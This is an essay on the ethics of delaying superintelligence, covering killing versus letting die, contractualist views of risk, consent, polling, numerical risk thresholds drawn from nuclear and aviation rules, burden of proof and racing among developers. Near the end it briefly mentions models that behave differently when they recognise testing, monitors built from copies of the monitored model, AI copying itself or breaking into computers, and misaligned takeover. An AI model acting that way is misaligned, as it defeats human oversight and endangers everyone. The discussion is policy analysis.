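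People who want faster AI often say that delay has victims too. In a discussion published by the Center for Humane Technology, Tristan Harris describes their idea of an "invisible graveyard" of everyone whom faster progress would have saved. Cancer alone kills almost ten million people a year. According to this argument, if AI could cure it, anyone who slows AI down is essentially letting people die.

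Whether delaying AI kills people or only lets them die depends on who delays it. McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, proposes a test for cases where someone takes away help or protection. Taking it away is killing if it was already complete and working by itself, and letting die if it was still in progress and needed more from the person who withdrew it. On this test, a man who knocks down a finished flood wall kills the people behind it, while a builder who abandons a half-built one lets them die. A company that pauses its own research is like the builder, since the cures don't exist yet.

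A government that bans the research is stopping someone else's help rather than withdrawing its own, like a man who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns. Most people would judge him much more harshly than a bystander who can swim but stays on the beach, and some would say he killed the swimmer. A ban therefore seems to need a stronger justification than a voluntary pause.

But a lifeguard endangers nobody by swimming out. The ban is more like a police officer stopping an ambulance that is about to speed through a crowd. The patient may die as a result, but the officer is protecting people whom the driver has no right to run over. The officer would be wrong to stop the ambulance if the chance of hitting anyone were one in a billion, so whether a ban is justified still depends on how large the risk is and how much of it the delay would remove.

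### Does the difference matter?

Consequentialists judge acts only by their results and deny that killing is in itself worse than letting someone die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes two cases the philosopher James Rachels used to argue for this view. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought Smith behaved no worse than Jones.

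The example may work only because Jones is so wicked. He wants the boy dead and could save him without putting anyone in danger. People who favour delaying AI want the patients to live, but they hold back because speeding up AI to save them might kill everyone else.

McMahan gives a better argument against relying heavily on the distinction. He imagines a choice between killing one person to save two and letting the two die, and doubts that how someone acts on one occasion could matter more than all the good in a whole human life. In the AI case, the weight of ten used above would mean letting 62 million people die to avoid causing about six million deaths on average, which would be hard to justify to the 62 million.

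The usual objection is that the same reasoning would let a surgeon kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Consequentialists often answer that people would stop trusting hospitals if surgeons did this, so a rule against it has better results. They can make a similar argument about AI. If any company could launch as soon as its own calculation came out favourably, the company that most underestimated the risk would probably launch first, so even someone who cares only about results has a reason to want a rule about who decides.

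The consequentialist reply also doesn't favour speed by itself, because counting lives can favour waiting, as the simplest calculation showed.

### Justifying the gamble to each person

Contractualists such as Finneron-Burns think that an act must be justifiable to each person it affects. The best-known version, by T. M. Scanlon, compares people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. On this view, doctors who can either save Ann from a fatal illness or spare other people a mild headache should save Ann, however many headaches there are. This seems to protect individuals more than adding up complaints does, but contractualists disagree about how to treat risk.

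Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, uses the example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated with one of these:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a separate 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.
- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children but is certain to fail for 1,000 others, whose names the doctors know.

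In the after-the-fact (*ex post*) form of contractualism, we look at how people actually end up. About 1,000 children will die with vaccine 2, and each has a much stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. So the doctors should choose vaccine 1.

Frick defends the before-the-fact (*ex ante*) form, which judges the choice by each child's prospects when the doctors make it. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) illustrates this by scoring full health at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. Vaccine 2 has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, compared with 8 for vaccine 1. Someone choosing for the sake of any one child would therefore choose vaccine 2. The doctors can tell even the families of those who die that they gave each child the best prospects, but they could not say this to the 1,000 named children under vaccine 3.

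Rüger finds the argument seductive but thinks contractualists should reject it. In one of his cases, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, all but one of them bulletproof. He will either shoot at the weak box, killing the woman inside, or shoot at the other 25. The glass of those 25 would crack, disfiguring the people inside and lowering their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, both forms of contractualism require sparing her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box. Each hostage's expected well-being is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at that box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so the before-the-fact form favours letting him kill whoever is inside. Rüger can't see why painting the glass should make that acceptable. He argues that the before-the-fact form still adds up small harms to many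 people, through each person's chances.

### Do everyone's prospects improve?

If superintelligence must be launched now or never, the before-the-fact form may well permit the gamble. At a 20% risk of extinction, a person who would otherwise live another 40 years gets an average of 1,120 years (80% of 1,400). A healthy woman of 20 with 60 years left also gains enormously. Someone who would never get the new medicine loses a fifth of her expected remaining life, perhaps eight years, but under a theory that satisfies the strongest individual claim, her claim is outweighed by those of people who stand to gain a thousand years.

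The agreement disappears when people can wait, because the young and healthy can delay the launch with little danger of dying first. Suppose a year of safety research would lower the extinction risk from 20% to 18%, a woman of 20 has a 0.07% chance of dying during that year, and a woman of 85 has an 8% chance. The table gives their average remaining years of life.

| | Launch now | Launch in a year | Better option |
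|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 20 | 1,120 | 1,148 | Wait, by 28 years |
| Woman of 85, if the medicine makes her young again | 1,120 | 1,057 | Launch, by 63 years |
| Woman of 85, if the medicine only stops her ageing further | 10 | 10.4 | Wait, by about five months |

In the first and third rows, the woman loses almost nothing by waiting, because a successful launch wouldn't lower her yearly chance of dying. Delay then improves everyone's prospects. The interests of the old and the young conflict only if a successful launch would bring rejuvenation.

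Where they do conflict, the before-the-fact form surprisingly gives the older woman the stronger claim, however many young people are on the other side, because she would lose 63 years by waiting and the younger woman would lose only 28 by not waiting. Priority for the worse off might strengthen her claim further. A patient who is certain to die within the year has a claim to 1,120 years. Her claim would still be stronger than a young person's even if the year's research could remove the risk completely, because the young person would then lose only 280 years by not waiting.

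Few people would accept that one dying patient could require everyone else to take a 20% risk of death. Some philosophers who refuse to weigh any number of headaches against a life would consider the number of people on each side here, because a 20% risk of death is closer to a death than a headache is. Another possible reason to reject the patient's demand is that a claim to rescue is weaker when the rescue would endanger other people. This reason again relies on the distinction between doing and allowing harm.

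Switching to the after-the-fact form may not help those who favour delay either. With vaccine 2, some child is practically certain to die, whereas a launch with a 20% risk of extinction has an 80% chance of causing no deaths. But many patients are sure to die during a year's delay, and each of them loses centuries of life if the launch would have gone well. The after-the-fact form was designed to protect the unlucky few, who in this case are mostly the people who die waiting.

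Both forms also rely on someone else's judgement of people's interests. Young children can't decide for themselves, so doctors can justify vaccine 2 by what is best for each child. But a surgeon can't justify operating on an adult who has refused by telling her afterwards that the odds were in her favour.

### Could everyone consent?

Medicine deals with this by requiring informed consent. In *Informed Consent Out of Context*, Hansson (2006) argues that the idea doesn't work for projects that affect people as a group. A patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else's. If everyone affected by a large engineering project could refuse it, each person would have a veto. If only one person in a million objected, a project that affected everyone alive would still face about 8,200 vetoes. But without a veto, people have lost "the right to opt out", and Hansson thinks what remains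 shouldn't be called informed consent.

Vetoes also couldn't settle whether to launch superintelligence or wait, because a young woman might veto the launch and a dying patient might veto the delay. Giving a veto only to the young woman assumes that launching needs permission and waiting doesn't.

Häggström accepts that individual vetoes would block too much. In his 2025 paper, he asks for democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and says that nothing like this exists. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls for the consent of a solid majority of humanity. He suspects that most people would think it mad to be asked whether they would accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000. A defender of Bostrom's calculation might answer that people misunderstand what is good for them. Häggström calls this paternalism, and objects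 to paternalism that might give people very long lives but would probably kill them.

He also thinks that Bostrom's failure to mention consent shows a "shockingly elitist mindset". That seems unfair to Bostrom's model. A doctor may work out which treatment offers the best prospects before she asks the patient, and Bostrom says his results don't amount to a policy. The criticism applies better to Bostrom's surgery comparison, which makes the launch look like a choice people would make for themselves.

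A majority vote has problems of its own. If 60% of the world agreed to a launch, about 3.3 billion people would face the risk without agreeing to it. The people who will die within a year make up less than 1% of the electorate, so the young and healthy could easily outvote them. Children have the most years at stake and couldn't vote. No institution could hold a worldwide vote today, and countries that disagreed about the risk would probably disagree about the question on the ballot.

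Still, societies already decide by majority on risks that no individual can escape, such as those from speed limits and nuclear power stations. Voters can decide wrongly, but the people who bear the risk can usually vote out those who imposed it. A company's customers and shareholders are a tiny, unrepresentative part of the people its AI might kill.

### What people say they want

Most Americans do not seem to accept the present pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports a late-September survey of 2,140 adults in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for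 the government to keep AI under human control.

Other polls agree. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, while 16% were unsure. More surprisingly, YouGov (2026) found that only 18% of Americans aged 45 or over thought AI was moving at about the right pace, compared with 28% of younger adults. If people considered only their own survival, older people should be the most in favour of speed. Bostrom suggests that people's stated wishes might not match their narrow interests because they love their grandchildren, care about future generations, or hold different beliefs about how dangerous AI is and how good life would be afterwards. They may also misjudge what is good for them.

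Emma Pierson, an AI professor, has a strong personal reason to want faster medical progress. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, June 2026), she writes that she carries a mutation that gives her a one in four risk of breast cancer by age 40. She is 35, and surgeons have just removed her ovaries. Her former mentor, Amodei, has predicted that AI could cut cancer deaths by 95%. Yet she hopes the most powerful new models will take longer to arrive, because she thinks institutions aren't ready for them.

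Her essay shows that someone who might gain a great deal from speed can sincerely prefer delay. But she doubts that AI will cure cancer soon, since trials take time and researchers haven't yet made full use of the AI they have. She therefore expects to give up much less than a patient who believes Amodei's forecast. She writes that if curing cancer were the only result of more powerful AI, she would cheer for it. Another patient with the same mutation and more faith in the technology could reasonably prefer speed.

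Polls about the pace of AI leave out most of what the trade involves, including the probability of extinction and the number of people who might die during a delay. Someone can think AI is moving too fast without worrying about extinction. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a 58-year-old truck driver who was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. Teslo (2026) argues in *Curing cancer won’t redeem AI* that people mainly fear losing their sense of purpose and control over their lives, which no cure would restore. The answers also don't show whether people want AI to arrive a year later or never, and Americans make up only about 4% of the world's population.

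Under Häggström's standard, developers would need evidence that most people agree to the risk, so these gaps don't help them. In the AP-NORC survey, at most 35% were content with the pace or wanted it faster, and nobody had asked them about a risk of extinction. But the survey doesn't show consent to a long pause either. It would be more useful for pollsters to offer people a specific choice, such as a launch this year with a 10% chance that everyone dies or a launch next year with an 8% chance, and tell them that about 62 million people would die in between. Pollsters could also ask people for the highest risk they would accept, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a person's Faust parameter.

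## Where could a risk threshold be set?

Nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start the First World War. He would hardly object to a company releasing an AI model with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. Anyone who thinks some models would be too dangerous to release therefore needs a risk threshold, a stated probability of catastrophe above which development or release must not go ahead.

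Bostrom's 97% and the economists' limits are the risk levels above which a now-or-never gamble does more harm than good on average. Most people who have proposed a limit for actual decisions choose a much lower one, from 2% down to one in ten billion.

### A personal limit

In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Aaronson defined a person's Faust parameter as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. These questions include how gravity fits with quantum theory and why anything exists. He confessed that his own Faust parameter "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

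Some readers took this threshold for Aaronson's estimate of the danger. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he distinguished the two, though his estimate was similar. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%, and thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. He also thought the chance of an existential catastrophe this century was much higher than 2% even without AI, which makes a technology that might prevent one more attractive.

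A personal limit depends on what the person expects in return. Aaronson set his limit for a gain in knowledge. A cancer patient might accept a higher risk for a cure but none for a theory of quantum gravity. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the extinction risk above which a person would want AI development to stop. He doesn't give a figure for his own limit but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts at more than 10%.

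He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If OpenAI could take a 2% risk with GPT-5, it could do the same with GPT-6 and GPT-7, and other companies could do so with every new Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The chance that humanity survives 35 such releases is

0.98³⁵ ≈ 49%

so by then extinction would be more likely than not. To keep the total risk from 35 releases down to 2%, each would have to carry a risk of less than about 0.06%.

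This calculation assumes that every release brings a new, independent risk. If the only danger were that a training method shared by all the companies didn't work, 34 safe releases would be good evidence that the 35th was safe too, and the total risk might be little more than 2%. But a method that keeps weaker models harmless may fail on a stronger one, so past safe releases are weaker evidence than that. A limit on the total risk from all releases would work whether or not the risks are independent, though someone would have to divide the allowed risk among the companies.

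Risk can also build up unnoticed when developers measure only what each model adds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that many developers compare a new model's risk with that of a baseline, such as their previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline's risk rises with every release, each increase can look small while the total keeps growing.

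### Putting a price on a year's delay

One participant in an online debate about pausing AI put the exchange rate for a year's delay at 0.1 percentage points of risk. That figure allows for wars, pandemics and other shocks during the delay, which might leave AI in less careful hands. The participant guessed that the chance of such a shock was about 1% a year. If a shock would raise the risk from AI by ten percentage points, the possibility of one would add 0.1 points of risk per year of delay, which is almost the entire figure. If natural deaths were the only harm from delay, the participant's exchange rate dropped to 0.002 points.

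In the simplest calculation, if extinction is as bad as the deaths it involves, a year's delay breaks even when it lowers extinction risk by 0.76 percentage points. Someone who would wait a year for a reduction of only 0.002 points therefore treats extinction as about 380 times as bad as those deaths (0.76 ÷ 0.002). The participant is mostly a longtermist, but this position is moderate by longtermist standards, since Bostrom's 2003 argument would justify a year's delay for a reduction of a ten-millionth of a point.

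Barnett would accept a one-year delay to cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but would refuse a ten-year delay to cut it by one. These two examples are consistent with a much wider range of views. Anyone who thinks extinction is at least as bad as the deaths it would cause should agree with the first. The second implies only that extinction is less than 7.6 times as bad as those deaths, so a person could think it five times as bad and agree with Barnett on both. Someone with an exchange rate of 0.1 points per year of delay would be indifferent in the second example.

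An exchange rate also gives a threshold for launching, if we know how fast research reduces the risk. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, another year's work on a system with a 1% risk lowers it by 0.1 percentage points. Someone with an exchange rate of 0.1 points should launch once the risk falls to 1%. The table shows the same calculation for a risk that starts at 20%.

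| Reduction that justifies a year's delay | Extinction compared with the deaths alone | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 points | Equally bad | 7.6% | 9 years |
| 0.1 points | 7.6 times as bad | 1% | 28 years |
| 0.01 points | 76 times as bad | 0.1% | 50 years |
| 0.002 points | 380 times as bad | 0.02% | 66 years |

The second column assumes that natural deaths are the only harm from waiting. If research removed half of the remaining risk each year, all the thresholds would be a fifth as high, because each year of waiting would remove a larger share of the risk. But the waits would be much shorter, at about 12 years for the last row.

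The participants disagreed about what most people would choose. One guessed that common sense was closer to 1 point than to 0.1. Accepting 1 point would imply that extinction is less bad than the deaths it involves, unless speed also brought large benefits besides saving lives, such as greater wealth. Another doubted that any government would knowingly accept an added risk of 0.1 points to get AGI a year sooner, and guessed 0.01. The participant who had proposed 0.1 replied that governments already accept large nuclear risks that they could reduce, and suspected that people would judge speeding up by a year differently from choosing not to slow down by a year, even if both added the same risk.

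Exchange rates, like the simplest calculation, set no limit on the total risk. The same participant guessed that most people who cared only about those now alive would also set a ceiling, and would delay indefinitely if they expected a launch to kill between 5% and 20% of the population. A workable rule probably needs both an exchange rate, to decide when more waiting is no longer worthwhile, and a ceiling, to decide whether a launch at that point would still be too dangerous.

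### Borrowing limits from other industries

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have used numerical risk limits for decades. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the American rule for aircraft. Failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of non-stop flying. In the UK's nuclear industry, according to Ziosi and colleagues, an annual risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

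Such figures partly reflect the risks people already live with. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes how the engineer Chauncey Starr chose risk limits for nuclear power. He set the upper limit at about 1 in 10,000 a year for each person, similar to the risks of everyday life. His design target was 1 in 100 million, about a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards.

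These are limits on individual risk, the yearly chance that a particular person dies. Societal risk is the chance of an event that kills many people at once. The difference matters little for a plant with few neighbours. If 1,000 people live near it and each faces a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the plant would kill one of them every ten years on average. But if AI carried a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of extinction, each person would face the same individual risk as the plant's neighbours, while expected deaths would be 820,000 a year.

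Even a one-in-a-million risk looks large on this scale:

8 billion × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths

Häggström calls this expected loss "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He takes it seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can give absurd results. If we also count the 10¹⁶ people who might one day live on Earth, the expected loss from the same one-in-a-million risk rises to ten billion lives.

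A limit can also mean something different when it is applied to another activity. Passengers spend only a few hours a year in the air, so a limit of one failure in a billion hours is very safe for them. If developers ran an AI system all year at the same hourly risk of extinction, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 114,000, almost nine times the level that the UK nuclear industry treats as broadly acceptable.

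Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the nuclear standard stricter because extinction would be a larger disaster. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) quotes him as saying that if a yearly meltdown risk of one in ten million is acceptable, the acceptable risk of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reports that Russell wants companies to prove that their yearly risk of losing control is no more than one in 100 million.

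Russell seems to have chosen his figure by judgement rather than calculation. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, gives the same limit of one in 100 million for extinction but starts from a meltdown risk of one in a million. If a meltdown killed 10,000 people, extinction would kill 820,000 times as many. Dividing the meltdown limit of one in ten million by that factor would give an extinction limit of about one in eight trillion, which is much stricter than Russell's.

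Russell's limit of one in 100 million is extremely strict by the standard of the simplest calculation. That risk means 82 expected deaths, about as many as occur naturally in 42 seconds. Limits on reactors don't have to allow for nearly as many deaths caused by waiting, because a town can usually get electricity from somewhere else while engineers make a reactor safer. If Russell's limit applied to the launch of superintelligence, and the risk started at 20%, research that removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year would take 160 years to meet it. Everyone now alive would probably be dead by then. If research removed half the remaining risk each year, the wait would be 24 years.

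### What physicists accepted

The best-known limit on a risk to everyone comes from the Manhattan Project and concerns the danger of igniting the atmosphere. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would let the work continue only if the calculated chance of ignition was below three in a million.

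The evidence for this limit is weak. Buck's article appeared 14 years after the first nuclear test, and people have retold it in different ways. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* says Compton approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. That is about nine times smaller than the limit, and it is an estimate of the danger rather than a limit set in advance. Buck also quoted Compton as saying that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of mankind, which sounds as if he would accept no risk at all.

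After the physicist H. C. Dudley repeated Buck's figure in 1975, Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, replied that ignition had never been a matter of probabilities and that "it is simply impossible" (reprinted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

Bethe was right about the atmosphere, but a calculation that rules out a disaster can be wrong. If one in 1,000 such calculations contained a serious mistake, and the danger were real in one in ten of those cases, the risk would be 1 in 10,000 even when the calculated risk was zero. Good theories and repeated checks can make such mistakes much rarer. Physicists had a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a superintelligence would do.

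Physicists later considered whether a particle collider about to open at Brookhaven in New York might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. One group calculated that the probability was below two in 100 million and found this reassuring. In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that with six billion people alive, that bound still allowed for up to 120 expected deaths. He argued that to be consistent with existing policy on radiation, the limit should be about one in ten billion a year, even without counting future generations.

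The 120 deaths were an upper bound, and the physicists also had theoretical reasons to think the disaster impossible. But Kent's advice about procedure doesn't depend on the collider's risk. He wanted people to agree on a limit for acceptable risk well before an experiment, with help from experts who had no stake in the experiment. Otherwise, scientists who have spent years on a machine can calculate the risk first and then decide that it is small enough.

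### The limits side by side

The next table applies each limit to the extinction of 8.2 billion people. The last column shows how long it takes for the same number of people to die naturally.

| Limit | Where it comes from | What it covers | Expected deaths | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Bostrom's now-or-never model | One launch | 8 billion | 128 years |
| 4.9% to 29% | Jones's model with γ = 2 and fast growth, without and with longer lives | Adopting AI | 400 million to 2.4 billion | 6 to 38 years |
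| 2% | Aaronson's Faust parameter | Answers to the greatest questions | 164 million | 2.6 years |
| 0.76 points | Simplest calculation | Each year gained | 62 million | 1 year |
| 0.1 points | Online debate, with outside dangers | Each year gained | 8.2 million | 48 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | UK nuclear industry, unacceptable above this | Each plant, each year | 820,000 | 5 days |
| 0.002 points | Online debate, natural deaths only | Each year gained | 164,000 | 23 hours |
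| 1 in 114,000 | US aviation limit, converted to a year | Each aircraft, each year of flying | 72,000 | 10 hours |
| 3 in a million | Compton, according to Buck | One project | 25,000 | 3.5 hours |
| 1 in a million | UK nuclear industry, broadly acceptable below this | Each plant, each year | 8,200 | 70 minutes |
| 1 in 3 million | Compton, in the other version | One test | 2,700 | 23 minutes |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | Stuart Russell | Each year | 8 to 82 | 4 to 42 seconds |
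| 1 in 10 billion | Kent | Each year | 0.8 | 0.4 seconds |

The highest limit is almost ten billion times the lowest. Most of this gap comes from the benefits people weigh against the risk. Bostrom and Jones weigh it against centuries of extra life or great wealth, while Kent was judging an experiment that would save nobody's life and could easily be postponed. A person who accepted the simplest calculation would take a one-in-a-million risk of extinction to get superintelligence 70 minutes sooner, which is 10,000 times Kent's limit.

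### Could anyone show that a limit had been met?

Estimates of the danger from AI differ enormously. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust and considers any number a wild guess. Some estimates are for extinction, and others are for the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

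Surveys of experts have the same problem. In a study described in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But the study counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify.

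A rough estimate can be enough to show that a limit has been broken. Amodei has put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI at 25%, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has put it at 10%. Even if only 1 in 1,000 of those catastrophes killed everyone, the extinction risk would be at least 1 in 10,000, which is 10,000 times Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million.

Showing that a system meets such a limit is far harder. If a system passes *n* independent tests without failing, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in *n*. To show that the rate was below one in 100 million, they would need about 300 million realistic tests without a failure. Häggström argues that no amount of testing can cover every situation a model will encounter, and notes that people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A model may also recognise that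 it is being tested and behave differently, so testers could rely on the results only if they already trusted the model.

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power break a possible accident into steps and estimate the probability of each, as Campos and colleagues explain. This lets aircraft engineers estimate very small risks without testing a plane for a billion hours. Suppose an accident happens only if three safety systems fail, and each fails once in 1,000 times. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion times. But if the same flaw causes every failure, all three fail together once in 1,000 times, a million times as often. AI safeguards could easily share a flaw, for example if developers used copies of the same model to do the work and to monitor it.

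Disagreement among experts also limits how low an honest risk estimate can be. Suppose a developer thinks its system is perfectly safe, but some well-informed critics put the extinction risk at 10%. To conclude that the risk is below one in a million, the developer must be at least 99.999% confident that the critics are wrong. Few people can justify that much confidence about a technology that nobody has built yet. So nobody is likely to show that a superintelligence meets the strictest limits in the table until researchers understand such systems much better.

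### Who should have to prove it?

If a limit is impossible to verify, what happens depends on who has the burden of proof. Developers won't be able to launch for a long time if they must first show that the risk is below one in a million, but critics may never be able to stop a launch if they must show that the risk is higher.

Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told US senators that developers should have to show regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them, as companies already do with nuclear power, aircraft and medicines. Häggström also puts this burden on developers. Russell admitted that "safe" is too vague a requirement, and proposed starting with proof that a system will not do certain clearly unacceptable things, such as copying itself or breaking into other computers. A system that passed could still be dangerous, but developers would have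 to learn to predict and control their systems to pass.

Demanding proof of safety can do harm. Aaronson thinks that campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s demanded ever more safety and made it so expensive that countries burned more fossil fuels, which damaged the climate. In the case of AI, demanding proof of safety could lead to 62 million deaths for every year that it delayed the cures.

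His alternative in 2023 was to let curiosity outweigh fear until AI had caused a tiny fraction of the harm that people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. Like Barnett's argument about aircraft and cars, this approach works only if earlier accidents give warning, and a misaligned superintelligence might give none. On the available evidence, the burden of proof should therefore fall on developers once a system might be able to take over, but requiring proof that the risk is below one in 100 million is probably too much if every year of delay means millions of deaths.

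Ziosi and colleagues explain that AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger extra safeguards. For example, OpenAI has one for AI that speeds up AI research to five times its 2024 pace for several months. Such a threshold determines when a company adds safeguards, but not how much risk may remain afterwards.

Hardly any company has answered that second question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety policies of 12 developers and found none that stated the maximum acceptable risk as both a probability and a severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of it would be acceptable. xAI gives a figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in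 damage, but none for losing control of its AI. Google DeepMind says it sets no acceptance criteria for the risk of misalignment.

Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which scored the companies against its own proposed standards. They looked only at written policies, and companies may be more careful in practice. The review also covers an older version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. But Ziosi and colleagues, writing in April 2026, also found that developers rarely express acceptable risk as the probability and severity of harm.

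Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the limit through a democratic process, as they do in aviation. Starr took a similar view of nuclear power. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, he thought experts in a democracy should measure a risk and let others decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West doubt the more speculative claims about extinction, but they also object to AI companies choosing their own limits.

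Until regulators act, companies could at least publish the limits they use. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reports a proposal by Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, that each company should calculate its "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence. He hopes that if several companies reached similar figures, governments would be more willing to agree on safety rules. A company's calculation might be badly wrong, and a promise to keep the risk of extinction below 1% would be very hard to check. But publishing the limit would let everyone see if the company later raised it to 2%.

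## Does a race change the acceptable risk?

A company that had promised never to launch at an extinction risk above 1% might still launch at 10% if it expected a rival to launch at 20%, and it could claim to have made everyone safer. A limit for humanity as a whole can therefore differ greatly from the one a developer thinks it should follow when it has rivals.

### Total and marginal risk

Total risk is the chance that anybody's AI causes extinction. Marginal risk is the amount one developer adds to the total, given what the others will do. It can be negative if the developer displaces someone more dangerous.

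Suppose five companies are about to finish equally dangerous AI systems. Only the first launch matters, and it carries a 20% risk of human extinction. If one company stops, another launches instead and the risk is still 20%, so each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero. Yet if all five stopped, there would be no risk from these systems.

Some people in the industry think in marginal terms. Amodei writes that Anthropic's purpose was to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believes Anthropic is trying its best but says it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying it and OpenAI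 were "gambling with our lives". Someone who shares their fears could stay to lower the total risk or leave because it is too high.

### Would someone less careful build it?

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that AI companies can afford costly precautions only while they have a lead. If the leaders paused now, he thinks, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (Mechanize, the company Barnett co-founded, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.) A developer who uses this argument to justify racing needs five premises:

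1. Someone else will build superintelligence if we don't.
2. Their system would be more dangerous than ours.
3. We may well finish first, and their system will then do no harm.
4. Our taking part won't make either system more dangerous.
5. We should do whatever makes the total risk lowest.

Suppose the rival's system carries a 20% risk and ours carries 10%. If we stop, the total risk is 20%. If we race and have an even chance of finishing first, it is 15%, the average of the two. Racing looks justified because it lowers the total risk, even though both systems are far above Aaronson's 2% limit and perhaps neither developer would launch without a rival.

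The result changes if our launch doesn't stop the rival from launching later. Humanity then has to survive both systems, and the total risk is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%. An aligned superintelligence might be able to prevent a more dangerous one, but a company that only sold access to a carefully built model would not stop a rival from launching.

It also changes if racing makes people hurry. With a competitor close behind, the rival might skip tests and raise its risk from 20% to 35%, and we might do the same and go from 10% to 15%. The total risk would then be 25%, five points higher than if we had stayed out. Even if our own risk stayed at 10%, racing would lower the total only if the rival's risk stayed below these levels:

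| Our chance of finishing first | Rival's risk must stay below |
|---|---|
| 25% | 23% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 80% | 60% |

The argument for racing is strongest for a developer that is already likely to win. It is weak for one that joins late, because its entry may mainly frighten the others into going faster. Racing might also bring cures forward, but by the simplest calculation, getting them a year earlier justifies only 0.76 percentage points of extinction risk.

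Developers also judge for themselves how careful they are. Two companies could each believe that their own system carries a 10% risk and the other's 20%, so both would race, though at most one of them can be right. If both systems carry 20%, racing can't lower the risk, and will raise it if either company hurries.

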